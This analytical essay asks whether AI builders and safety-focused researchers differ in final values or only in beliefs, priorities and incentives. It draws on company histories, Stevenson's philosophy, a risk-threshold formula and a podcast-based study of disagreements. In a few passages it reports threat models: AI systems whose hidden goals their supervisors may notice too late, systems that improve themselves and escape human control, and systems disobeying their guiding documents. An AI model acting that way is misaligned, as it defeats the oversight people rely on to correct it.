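# Whether AI Builders and Safety-Focused Researchers Differ in Values or Only in Priorities

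## Who the builders and the safety-focused researchers are

Builders are the engineers, executives and investors whose main work is to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable or to bring them to market. Safety-focused researchers work both inside and outside AI companies, mainly to prevent these systems from causing severe harm. The two groups often describe each other as opponents, and members of each regularly say that the other wants something different.

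It is hard to tell whether they are right because disagreements over AI with different causes sound much alike from outside. Two people may disagree because their ultimate values differ, or because they share those values but would spend next year's money and effort on different things. They may also expect different events or hold jobs that reward different conduct.

### AGI, alignment and existential risk

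Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though its exact definition isn't settled. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI as autonomous systems able to do the economically valuable work that people do now, according to Fortune (2024). Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later sued it, told a jury in 2026 that AGI is AI "as smart as any human", according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). A system could do most paid work and still fall short of the smartest human at something, so two people who give different dates for AGI may not disagree.

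Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend them to pursue. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares the difficulty to chess, where a grandmaster can easily spot a novice's bad moves but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's. People who supervise a system more competent than themselves are in the novice's position, and if the system's goals conflict with theirs, they may find out too late.

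Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its future. This includes cases where people survive but can never again steer events. Some AI researchers fear that AGI could escape human control and cause either outcome, and OpenAI has employed people to work on preventing this since it was founded.

### Where the two groups overlap

Builders train larger models, make them cheaper to run, turn them into products and raise the money for all of this. Safety-focused researchers test models for dangerous behaviour, devise training methods that make them more reliable, study what happens inside them, or work on rules for AI companies. In practice these tasks overlap. At Anthropic, for example, three kinds of work need the same models. Making a language model more efficient is what the company calls capabilities research. Inventing a way to train the model to be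 more honest is "alignment capabilities", and looking for the ways in which that training fails is "alignment science".

The work of builders and safety-focused researchers can overlap, as it does in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and training then pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. The resulting model follows instructions better, which is a gain for alignment, and it is also a product that customers will pay for. Anthropic reports that people in the safety field often debate whether the method "really" was safety research; the company believes that it was. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* names Paul Christiano as one of the method's leading architects. Christiano later headed safety work at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

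Anthropic's founders defend the mixture by arguing that the most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level, which researchers could not study without access to such systems. They concede that research begun for the sake of safety may speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. Safety-focused researchers disagree about this approach. According to Justen, some regard Anthropic as hypocritical and as one more company advancing a technology that could wreak havoc. Others think that only a cautious company at the frontier can do the necessary research and push its competitors to adopt better practices. Justen works for a journalism centre whose funder, Coefficient Giving, has long supported the second group, and he discloses the connection.

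OpenAI has had several short-lived safety teams. It announced one called Superalignment in 2023, pledging it 20% of the company's computing power, and dissolved it in May 2024 after both leaders left, as The Next Web recounts. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The AGI Readiness team ended that October, when its leader resigned. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported the end of a third team, with seven members, in early 2026. When the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left that summer, the company put research and safety under one executive, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

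Individuals also move between the two groups. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which has put more than $530 million into work on the risks of advanced AI. He joined Anthropic in January 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who now wants AI development to stop, has changed position the most. Around 1998 he wrote that the foundation of his ethics was reaching the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence, as fast as possible. He later tried to design a benevolent AI but never found an answer that satisfied him. In 2010, already worried about safety, he introduced the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to the man who became their first major investor.

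### From the founding of OpenAI to the calls for a slowdown

OpenAI was founded partly out of distrust of Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly not stop developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. Musk testified to a more personal reason, saying that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). This is Musk's version, given while he was suing OpenAI for more than $150 billion. The jury rejected the suit because he had filed it too late, and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150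 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

OpenAI's founders meant both to build AI and to guard against its dangers. The laboratory opened in December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges. In its announcement (OpenAI, 2015), Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that it was hard to gauge how much good human-level AI might do, or how much harm it might do "if built or used incorrectly". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted them as wanting AI to spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", but the copy of the announcement on OpenAI's site lacks the word "safely". A few weeks before the announcement, Altman had proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the laboratory released any technology that might endanger humanity, according to an email that OpenAI has since published.

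Five years later, some of OpenAI's staff came to distrust OpenAI much as its founders had distrusted Google. Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. Accounts of why he left differ. Fortune reports a concern that OpenAI put commercial products ahead of safety. In an interview summarised by The Decoder, Amodei says he lost trust in the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders and denies that he left over technical disagreements. A Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by To Vima, also describes years of fighting over power and credit, including a long effort by Amodei to keep Brockman off the language-model project.

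The parting was friendly in public. In a farewell that OpenAI (2020) published, Amodei told his co-workers, "We share the same goal of safe artificial general intelligence to benefit humanity." Because people are polite on such occasions, a long memo from his final weeks is better evidence of what he thought. In it he distinguished "market" companies, which hope to improve the world by selling useful products, from "public-good" companies, which do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. His ideal company was 75% public good and 25% market. Brockman instead traced the difference to a 2016 conversation in which he had wanted to tell all Americans what was coming, while Amodei preferred to tell the government first.

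ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and brought the argument to the public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk signed it, but the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not, as Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) pointed out. That spring the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it. The question of values and priorities arises because some of the most prominent builders acknowledged the danger, while the leaders of the largest companies did not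 sign the letter asking for a pause.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it (O'Brien, 2023). Nearly all of the company's roughly 800 employees signed a letter demanding his return, and he returned as chief executive four days after his removal, according to Good Morning America. People often remember the episode as a revolt by the safety camp. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide from the news agency AFP, describes it as a coup "led by safety-focused colleagues".

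The better evidence suggests that the board removed Altman because it had lost trust in him, rather than over safety. According to the summary OpenAI published, WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the affair, found that trust between the board and Altman had broken down and that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI had an interest in that finding, but two former board members who had wanted Altman out later gave testimony that fits it. Helen Toner described a pattern of behaviour related to his honesty, his candour and his "resistance of board oversight", and Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", as Fortune (2026) reported. The dispute still bears on safety, because Altman's own 2015 plan had made the board the check on dangerous releases, and a chief executive who resists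 the board weakens that check even when they disagree about something else.

Departures continued, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed four people from OpenAI's safety, ethics and alignment leadership who had left by August 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in September that many people who build AI worry that it could severely damage or destroy humanity, but did not count them. Employees of AI companies had called in July for ways to slow AI development deliberately, and Amodei called for a slowdown in September.

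Most of this record consists of emails, memos and sworn testimony from founders and executives. It contains much less about the engineers who work for them.

### Why "two camps" is a simplification

Several groups besides the builders and safety-focused researchers have a stake in the argument. One is AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as bias, surveillance and lost accountability. Their field took shape in the mid-2010s, partly through research on racial bias in facial recognition and in the software courts use in sentencing. Timnit Gebru, who studied bias at Google until 2020, is one of its leading figures. AI ethics researchers share the safety field's suspicion of unregulated companies, but many question whether speculative disasters should draw attention away from harms people suffer now.

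Accelerationists think AI should advance as fast as possible. Their online movement, "effective accelerationism" or e/acc, began on Twitter in late 2022. Its philosophy, drawn loosely from physics, is that intelligence is destined to spread through the universe and need not remain biological. The investor Marc Andreessen popularised a milder version. Its supporters warn that regulation would give power to governments and large companies, and that every delay means deaths that better technology could have prevented. By Justen's estimate, fewer people use the e/acc label now than in 2024. Investors and officials close to the Trump administration have adopted much of the movement's outlook.

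Many university computer scientists belong to no faction. They tend to doubt that AGI is near, and people in industry tend to think they are out of touch. They are also a shrinking share of the profession. According to Justen, 71% of new AI PhDs go into industry and 20% stay in academia, whereas the split was about even in 2011. The best-known statement of the doubters' view comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who argue that AI is a "normal technology", transformative in the way electricity was.

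Journalists and commentators have struggled for years to classify the people in the AI debate. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (Schneier on Security, 2023) divides them into people worried about far-future risks, people alarmed by present harms, and people motivated by business or national security. Fortune (2023) counts "at least three extremes". The Internet Governance Project (2026) instead classifies the stories people tell about AI. In the first, development should slow down under global control. In the second, the goal is to win a race, and in the third, digital technology should develop under ordinary market constraints. In its view, the leading AI companies and the US government spent the summer of 2026 trying to tell the first two stories at once.

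AFP's guide of September 2026 has three camps: the "doomers", a mostly hostile name for people who think catastrophe likely; the accelerationists; and a cautious middle made up largely of big companies. Set beside what these people do for a living, the camps look like this:

| Person | Main work | Camp in AFP's guide |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Runs Anthropic | Doomers |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Computer scientist, formerly at Google | Doomers |
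| Yoshua Bengio | Computer scientist | Doomers |
| Yann LeCun | Computer scientist | Accelerationists |
| Jensen Huang | Runs the chipmaker Nvidia | Accelerationists |
| Marc Andreessen | Investor | Accelerationists |
| Sam Altman | Runs OpenAI | Cautious middle |

AFP sorts people into three camps by what they expect from AI and how fast they want it to arrive. People in the same occupation fall into different camps, and all three include chief executives. Amodei, whose company trains some of the most capable models, is in the same camp as Yudkowsky, who would shut such companies down. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could end in catastrophe, while LeCun has spent years calling those warnings overblown.

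## How to tell a difference in values from a difference in priorities, beliefs or incentives

Hinton and LeCun disagree about whether advanced AI is likely to end in catastrophe. Their dispute is about what will happen, and it doesn't show that they want different things. In *Ethics and Language* (1944), the American philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disputes about what is true from disputes about what people want, and philosophers still start from his distinction.

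### Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

Two people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true. They disagree in attitude when each is for or against something and they cannot both get their way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* repeats several of Stevenson's examples. In one, two people want to have dinner together, but one wants a restaurant with music and the other a quiet one. In another, John's mother doesn't want him to play football. He accepts what she says about the dangers but still wants to play, so more facts about injuries would not settle the matter. Builders would be in John's position if they accepted a safety researcher's whole forecast and still wanted to go ahead.

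Most disputes involve disagreement in both attitude and belief. A union that wants higher wages and a company that refuses them have opposed attitudes, but they may also disagree about how far the cost of living has risen or what the company can afford. Stevenson held that such a dispute ends when the two sides come to want the same settlement, even if they never agree about the company's earnings. Agreeing on every fact doesn't end it if their aims are still opposed. Similarly, a builder and a safety researcher could support the same rule on testing AI models while disagreeing about the chance of disaster.

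Stevenson also distinguished disagreement in attitude from disagreement *about* attitudes, which is a disagreement in belief. A safety researcher who says builders care more about money than about human survival is making a factual claim about builders' attitudes, and it may be false.

Two people differ in values only if they want different things for their own sake (different final values) or give the same final values different weights. Opposing attitudes toward AI don't establish such a difference, because people want some things only as a means. Suppose two people both want as many human beings as possible to live long and healthy lives. One opposes a pause in AI development because she expects AI to cure diseases, and the other supports the pause because he expects AI to escape control. They disagree about the pause only because they hold different beliefs about its effects.

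### Two meanings of "only priorities"

To a psychologist who studies values, saying that people share the same values and "only" have different priorities sounds close to a contradiction. Milton Rokeach argued in *The Nature of Human Values* (1973) that all people form their attitudes from relatively few "terminal" values, and he measured how they ranked them, according to the encyclopedia entry *Milton Rokeach*. Shalom Schwartz, who developed the theory of ten basic values that many researchers now use, writes that people's values "form an ordered system of priorities that characterize them as individuals" (Schwartz, 2022). People seldom think about this order until they face a decision in which two values they cherish conflict.

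Surveys support the idea that people share most values but rank them differently. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) used data from national samples, schoolteachers and college students across 63 nations. Respondents rated each value as a guiding principle in their own lives. On average, benevolence, self-direction and universalism ranked highest and power ranked at or near the bottom. The order closely matched this international average in 83% of the samples, but individuals within each society had quite different priorities.

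These studies suggest what to expect from people who work on AI, although they did not survey them. Almost any two groups would say that they value survival, health and freedom, so it would tell us little if builders and safety researchers both did. *Values Theory and Research* gives the example of breathing, which everyone prefers to asphyxiation, leaving values researchers no differences to study. If the two groups do differ in values, they are more likely to differ in how they rank values that both hold.

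Two people can rank their values identically but give them different value weights. Both may put human survival first and curing disease second, yet only one would accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction to have the cures ten years sooner. Rating scales detect this difference poorly, because a respondent can rate two values as supremely important without choosing between them. Schweiger Gallo, Bilsky and colleagues (2015) criticised earlier instruments for this weakness in *On the Relative Importance of Personal Values* and had people compare values in pairs.

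In everyday speech, though, "priority" often means a working priority, the problem that a person or organisation gives time and money to first. A hospital employs both surgeons and infection-control nurses, and the time surgeons spend operating isn't evidence that they don't care about infections. People choose their work partly by skill and partly by what others are already doing.

How people spend their working time can be a poor guide to what they consider important. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gives some weight to the argument that this job is less important because most of the danger comes from AI systems that would disobey such a document. He also calls restraint on AI development extremely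 important but says it is not the focus of his work. He chose the job partly because he thought his background suited it.

### Three tests, and where they fail

One way to find the cause of a dispute is to imagine removing a possible cause and ask whether the dispute would continue. This test can be applied separately to beliefs, working priorities and incentives. There is no such test for values, so the case for a difference in values depends on ruling out the other three explanations.

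| Kind of difference | What the two sides differ in | What would end the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Facts and forecasts | Agreement on all of them (belief test) |
| Working priorities | What they spend time and money on first | Enough time and money for both tasks (resources test) |
| Incentives | The rewards and pressures of their jobs | An exchange of jobs, pay and competitors (position test) |
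| Values | Final values, or the weights they give them | None of the above |

One test is to imagine that builders and safety researchers agreed on every fact and forecast about AI. If they still disagreed about what to do, the cause would be something other than beliefs. It would not necessarily be values, since incentives could also divide them if one side's income depended on its position. Even if the dispute ended, their values might still differ. For example, if everyone knew that a certain system would kill its makers within a week, people with very different values would all leave it switched off.

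Nobody can carry out the belief test in full, because nobody can settle the forecasts. The closest substitute is to ask people for their cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their minds. A builder might say that she would stop if the risk were above 10%, and a safety researcher that he would go ahead only if it were below 0.1%. Their answers would show that the facts matter to both of them, and the gap between the figures would suggest that they weigh the outcomes differently.

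The **resources test** is to consider whether people would still disagree if there were enough time and money for both tasks. Two teams that quarrel over a company's computers would have no reason to if the company bought enough for both. The test doesn't help when people disagree about whether a system should exist, because more money for building it would make matters worse. It can also miss a difference in values, because people who would sacrifice different things in a shortage look alike when there is enough for everything.

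One way to test for incentives is to imagine that each side had the other's job, pay and competitors. If each then began to argue the other's old case, incentives would explain the dispute. People who move from one side to the other are a rough version of this experiment, but they choose where they go, often because they already agree with something about the place. They also get new colleagues and information along with the new salary, and any of these might change their minds.

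Carlsmith expected such pressures and described them before he started. He decided to accept shares in Anthropic for the time being, but thought that owning them might bias his judgement of whether a model was safe. It could also leave his judgement intact but make the best choice for him as a shareholder different from the best choice for the world. An Anthropic employee commented on his post that they thought shares had only a tiny influence on their own judgement, compared with their social circle and a secure, high-status job. Another commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them.

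Beliefs, values and incentives shape one another, which weakens all three tests. Stevenson thought that group pressures lead people into opposed attitudes more directly than into opposed beliefs. Schwartz and Bardi count social position among the sources of people's value priorities. A few years in a job may therefore change what someone wants as well as what they have an incentive to say.

Values can also shape beliefs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was working on safety at OpenAI when friends asked why he wasn't more afraid of AI. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he gave what he called an emotional answer. He had spent his life opposing people who fear and suppress the intelligence of others, and he was reluctant to treat a clever machine as they had treated clever children. He also doubted that a superintelligence could master all of moral philosophy and never question a pointless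 goal, partly because he regards knowledge as a means of moral improvement. If new evidence persuaded him that he was wrong about machines, it might also weaken his faith in education. The belief test requires him to change his forecast while keeping his values the same, which may not be possible.

### The same conduct from different causes

Stevenson imagined someone watching a chess expert make a weak opening move against a novice. The expert may believe the move is strong or may want to give the novice a chance, and the observer can't tell which from the move alone. Decisions about AI are ambiguous in the same way, because the same decision can come from different beliefs or different goals.

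Let p be the chance that building an AI system ends in disaster, B the gain if it succeeds and L the loss if it doesn't. Count not building as zero. The expected value of going ahead is then

(1 − p)B − pL

which is above zero when p is below B/(B + L). That fraction is the highest risk worth taking. For someone to whom the disaster would be 99 times as bad as success would be good, B is 1, L is 99 and the threshold is 1%. For someone to whom it would be nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%.

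| Chance of disaster (p) | Loss (L), with B = 1 | Threshold | Expected value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99 | 1% | +0.9 | Go ahead |
| 20% | 99 | 1% | −19 | Stop |
| 5% | 9 | 10% | +0.5 | Go ahead |
| 5% | 99 | 1% | −4 | Stop |

The people in the top two rows have the same values but different beliefs, while those in the bottom two agree about the risk but weigh the loss differently. In each pair, one person goes ahead and the other stops, so no one could tell the pairs apart from their actions alone. To explain a person's choice, we need to know both the risk they expect and the risk they would accept.

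Readers easily confuse the risk a person would accept with the risk that person expects. Aaronson wrote that he might accept a chance of existential catastrophe as high as 2% in return for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and he called this his "Faust parameter". If outcomes are weighted by their probability, a 2% threshold means counting the catastrophe as 49 times as bad as the answers would be good. Some readers took the threshold as his forecast. His actual forecast was also about 2%, for the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. The two figures match by coincidence, since the threshold was for a different bargain.

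The formula doesn't fully separate values from beliefs, because B and L each combine a forecast with a value. For example, how many diseases AI would cure is a forecast, while how much the cures count is a value. Two people with the same final values will have different thresholds if one expects AI to end most diseases and the other expects it to improve office software. So the bottom two rows show a difference in values only if both people expect the same results from success and from disaster.

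Treating p as a fixed number is also a simplification. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", because the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. Giving each way of building, fast or careful, its own p allows for this. But much then depends on how far care lowers the risk, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

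Not building is worth zero only if nobody else builds either. Suppose a rival would certainly build the same system, with a chance of disaster q. If the gains B and losses L are the same whoever builds it, they don't affect the choice, and taking the rival's place is better whenever p is below q. Someone who would otherwise accept at most a 1% risk would then build at a 20% risk to prevent a rival from building at 25%. The argument fails if the rival builds anyway and the newcomer only adds to the race.

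### Three hard cases

A safety researcher can join a leading AI company without changing sides. Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic, thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's whole future. He doesn't think the medical and economic benefits currently justify developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks the only viable justification is that someone else may develop it anyway, and he would support the right kind of global ban until people understand much better how to develop it safely. He thinks even entirely selfish people would probably gain from a delay of a few years.

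Carlsmith could therefore take the job without changing his values. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be, and that his own work there may help. Critics who think the company makes the danger worse differ from him mainly in their beliefs. Other critics might say that nobody should work for a harmful organisation, whatever good they do inside it. Carlsmith treats this as a separate moral question, and thinks some safety researchers are right to work even at companies he considers worse than Anthropic. Agreeing on the facts would not settle that dispute, and the formula cannot represent it because it weighs outcomes, not whether taking part is permissible.

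Two of Carlsmith's colleagues made opposite choices in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger, a safety researcher, stayed at Anthropic. Coxon was the builder of the two, having worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its abilities.

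Coxon and Hubinger had the same employer and broadly agreed about the danger. Coxon also objected that private companies should not be making such decisions alone, but that principle doesn't explain the difference, since Carlsmith holds a similar view and joined anyway. Coxon and Hubinger may disagree about whether staying does any good, or about whether it is right to take part. Their circumstances may also differ. We can't tell from their public statements which of these explains the difference.

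The second case is the executive who states a high risk and keeps building. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Amodei has said there is a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Taken literally, going ahead at that risk makes sense only to someone who thinks the disaster would be less than three times as bad as success would be good. That would be an astonishing view of extinction, but "really, really badly" may include much milder outcomes. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) also argues that not building would deprive humanity of the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers, so he is not comparing a world with AI to one without it. If he expects someone less careful to build it otherwise, we can infer almost nothing from his decision about how he weighs survival against progress.

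A financial motive would explain the same conduct. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The call itself does little to separate the explanations, because a sincere person who had become more worried would make it, but a slowdown that binds every company also hurts the leader less than stopping alone. If Anthropic gave up its lead while its rivals carried on, that would be stronger evidence of sincere concern. Carlsmith hopes the company would do so if necessary, but he is wary of plans that depend on it.

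Elon Musk has come closer than Amodei to stating a different value. *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that when Musk presented Grok 4, a model from his company xAI, in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that even if it weren't, he would like to be alive to see it. Musk imagines the bad outcome and says how he feels about it, which is part of what the belief test requires. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took him to mean that he would accept a catastrophe as long as he had a front-row seat. But wanting to witness something is different from being willing to cause it. Musk would have revealed a difference in values if he had said he would build the system even if stopping would prevent the harm.

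Marcus is an example of the third case, a sceptic who wants strict precautions against an unlikely disaster. Until that month he had thought human extinction through AI vanishingly unlikely. Marcus explains in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically* that Musk's conduct led him to raise his estimate to "maybe 3%", which he believed was still lower than most people's in the industry. ("P(doom)" means a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes catastrophe.) Yet he wants legal liability, audits, malpractice standards and international treaties, partly because he also fears harms that the 3% leaves out. These fall well short of extinction, and he is especially worried about people misusing AI.

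Strict precautions can make sense even at a 1% risk, and supporting them doesn't require unusual values. Suppose a set of rules would halve the risk from 1% to 0.5%. The benefit of the rules is the fall in risk multiplied by B + L. For someone with B = 1 and L = 99, that is 0.5, so the rules would be worth having even if they meant sacrificing nearly half of the gains from AI. Someone with B = 1 and L = 9 would happily build at a 1% risk without any rules, but would still give up as much as 5% of the gains to have them. Support for precautions is therefore weak evidence about a person's values, and how much of the gains the person would give up for them is much better evidence.

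## Beliefs about how likely disaster is and how it would come about

Some people who know both groups well think builders and safety researchers want the same future but disagree about whether people can control AI on the way there. If so, the two groups differ in their beliefs, and better evidence could in principle end the dispute.

### The argument from shared ends

In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, a 2022 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the essayist Scott Alexander was struck by how friendly the two groups were. He wrote that AI worked as if oil companies and Greenpeace went to the same parties as members of one "fossil fuel community". Two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, and people worried about safety had founded both companies, and later Anthropic. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence.

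A reply, AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, offers a philosophical reason for the friendship. Both groups believe that "the long-term goal of humanity should be a technological utopia" and that AGI is the most useful tool for building it. They disagree mainly about how hard it will be to align AGI with human values. Oil companies and environmentalists share no comparable belief, since some environmentalists don't want abundant energy at all and many others want it from different sources. Safety researchers are more like the few environmentalists who expect the world to keep using fossil fuels and try to make them cleaner.

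The argument that the two groups don't differ in values has three premises: both want a flourishing technological future, both think AGI is the best way to reach it, and they disagree mainly about how hard AI is to control.

The premise about a shared future is plausible for the people these essays describe, founders of AI companies and the safety researchers around them. But neither essay includes a survey, and many builders are outside that group. An engineer who took the job for the salary, or an investor who hopes for a good return, may have no opinion about humanity's long-term goals.

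Friendship between the two groups is also poor evidence of shared values, because Alexander attributes much of it to strategy. The companies gave safety researchers money, jobs and access to the newest models. Hostility would have put these at risk, along with the goodwill of AI researchers in general. Shaming the companies would have hurt the ones that cared most about safety and let others that cared less take the lead. Using invented dates, Alexander asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to reach it in 2044. Safety researchers would have had the same reasons to cooperate with builders whose values they didn't share.

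The premise that AGI is the best route is easier to reject, and the AI Impacts essay does reject it. The essay asks whether it would be better to work directly on problems such as disease and energy, and calls for more people who care about progress but refuse to accept that AGI is inevitable. Someone may oppose AGI as a means because they think it is too dangerous, which is a belief, or because they think people ought to solve their own problems, which is closer to a value.

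Even if all three premises were true, the groups could still weigh their values differently, because people who want the same utopia may accept different levels of risk to reach it sooner. The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that the groups' final values overlap. Whether beliefs explain the rest of the dispute depends on what people disagree about.

### Where optimists and pessimists contradict each other

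Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the answer in nearly every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Many of the guests are AI researchers, executives or investors, and they often talk for two or three hours. The study first appeared in December 2025, and the researchers revised it in September 2026.

Language models did the reading. They summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI, picked out 1,943 conclusions and listed the premises behind each one, including those the guest had left unstated. They sorted the premises into five types:

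| Type | What it states | Example from a guest |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | What is or was the case | Countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough (Yann LeCun) |
| Forecast | What will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually (LeCun) |
| Causal | What leads to what | Automation produces gaps in wealth and opportunity (Ray Dalio) |
| Definitional | What a term means | True connection requires being deeply seen and understood (Eugenia Kuyda) |
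| Evaluative | What is good or bad | Real human interaction is preferable (Andrew Huberman) |

Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, did each task separately, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared their answers and made the final decision. The models then paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one and checked whether one person could hold both. When one person could not, they looked for premises that contradicted each other. They also checked whether settling one contradiction would remove another. A contradiction that did not depend on any other counted as a root disagreement.

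Two doctoral students checked the extraction of arguments by extracting them from 30 summaries themselves and then reviewing the models' work on the same summaries. In the November 2025 version, one or both had reservations about 11 of 109 arguments. By June 2026, both accepted 196 of 200 without reservation, and neither found anything invented. The check did not cover the later steps, in which the models decided which premises clashed and which clashes were roots.

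On existential risk, 82% of the 9,182 pairs truly conflicted. The table gives the average share of each premise type among the root disagreements, for this topic and two others:

| Type of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | AI and human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 6.7% | 29.6% |
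| Definitional | 4.0% | 0.2% | 10.4% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements on existential risk are about causes and forecasts. A typical example is the disagreement between LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether the history of countermeasures is relevant to a disaster that allows no second attempt. LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe over decades of refinement, while Yampolskiy thinks a guarantee of safety is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine.

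Values counted for more when guests discussed AI companions. Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, said that 80% of conversations with it make users feel better immediately. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman argued from a preference for real human interaction and didn't dispute such results, so better measurements wouldn't settle the matter. The contrast with existential risk is suggestive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the relationship debate has only 65 conclusions on its two sides.

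The 11.1% does not measure how far people's final values differ. Some premises that the models classified as evaluative are rules about evidence, such as Marc Andreessen's claim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, so the figure overestimates differences in values. But evaluations make up 16% of all the contradictions about existential risk, almost exactly their share of the premises. Their share falls to 11% only among the roots, so the lower figure depends on a judgement the students did not check.

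A more serious objection is that the guests left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated, so a study of transcripts might mistake silence for agreement. Koçak and colleagues reply that their models recover these premises by inferring what the speaker must have assumed for the argument to make sense. That works for a premise such as "extinction is bad", but it is much less likely to recover how much weight a speaker gives to each value. If a builder and a safety researcher both say that extinction would be terrible and curing cancer wonderful, the models will detect no contradiction, even if one of them would accept fifty times as much risk of extinction as the other for the cure.

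Their other reply is that experts who argued with each other for weeks in 2023 also disagreed about causes and forecasts, although they had every chance to reveal any unstated values. This is weaker support than it seems, because the organisers asked participants for probabilities and did not include a difference in values among the four explanations they set out to test.

The podcast study also compares optimists with pessimists rather than builders with safety researchers. The two divisions overlap somewhat, since technical people from industry had a little over half the odds that academics had of reaching a pessimistic conclusion rather than a neutral one. But the guests also include historians, economists and musicians, and all of them were speaking in public.

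### Tools, agents and the routes to disaster

Koçak and colleagues also grouped the arguments by how each side thinks a disaster would happen or why it would not. These were among the most common on each side:

| Question | Optimists | Pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| How fast could AI become powerful enough to matter? | Progress is narrow and gradual, with no near-term path to superintelligence (10 speakers) | AI systems will improve themselves and escape human control (10 speakers) |
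| Can people determine what AI wants? | AI lacks the drives that evolution gave people, such as the drive to dominate (5 speakers) | A superintelligence with the wrong goals will leave no place for humanity (12 speakers) |
| Where does the danger come from? | People will misuse AI, which has no will of its own (8 speakers) | A few states or organisations will use AI to gain lasting control (7 speakers) |

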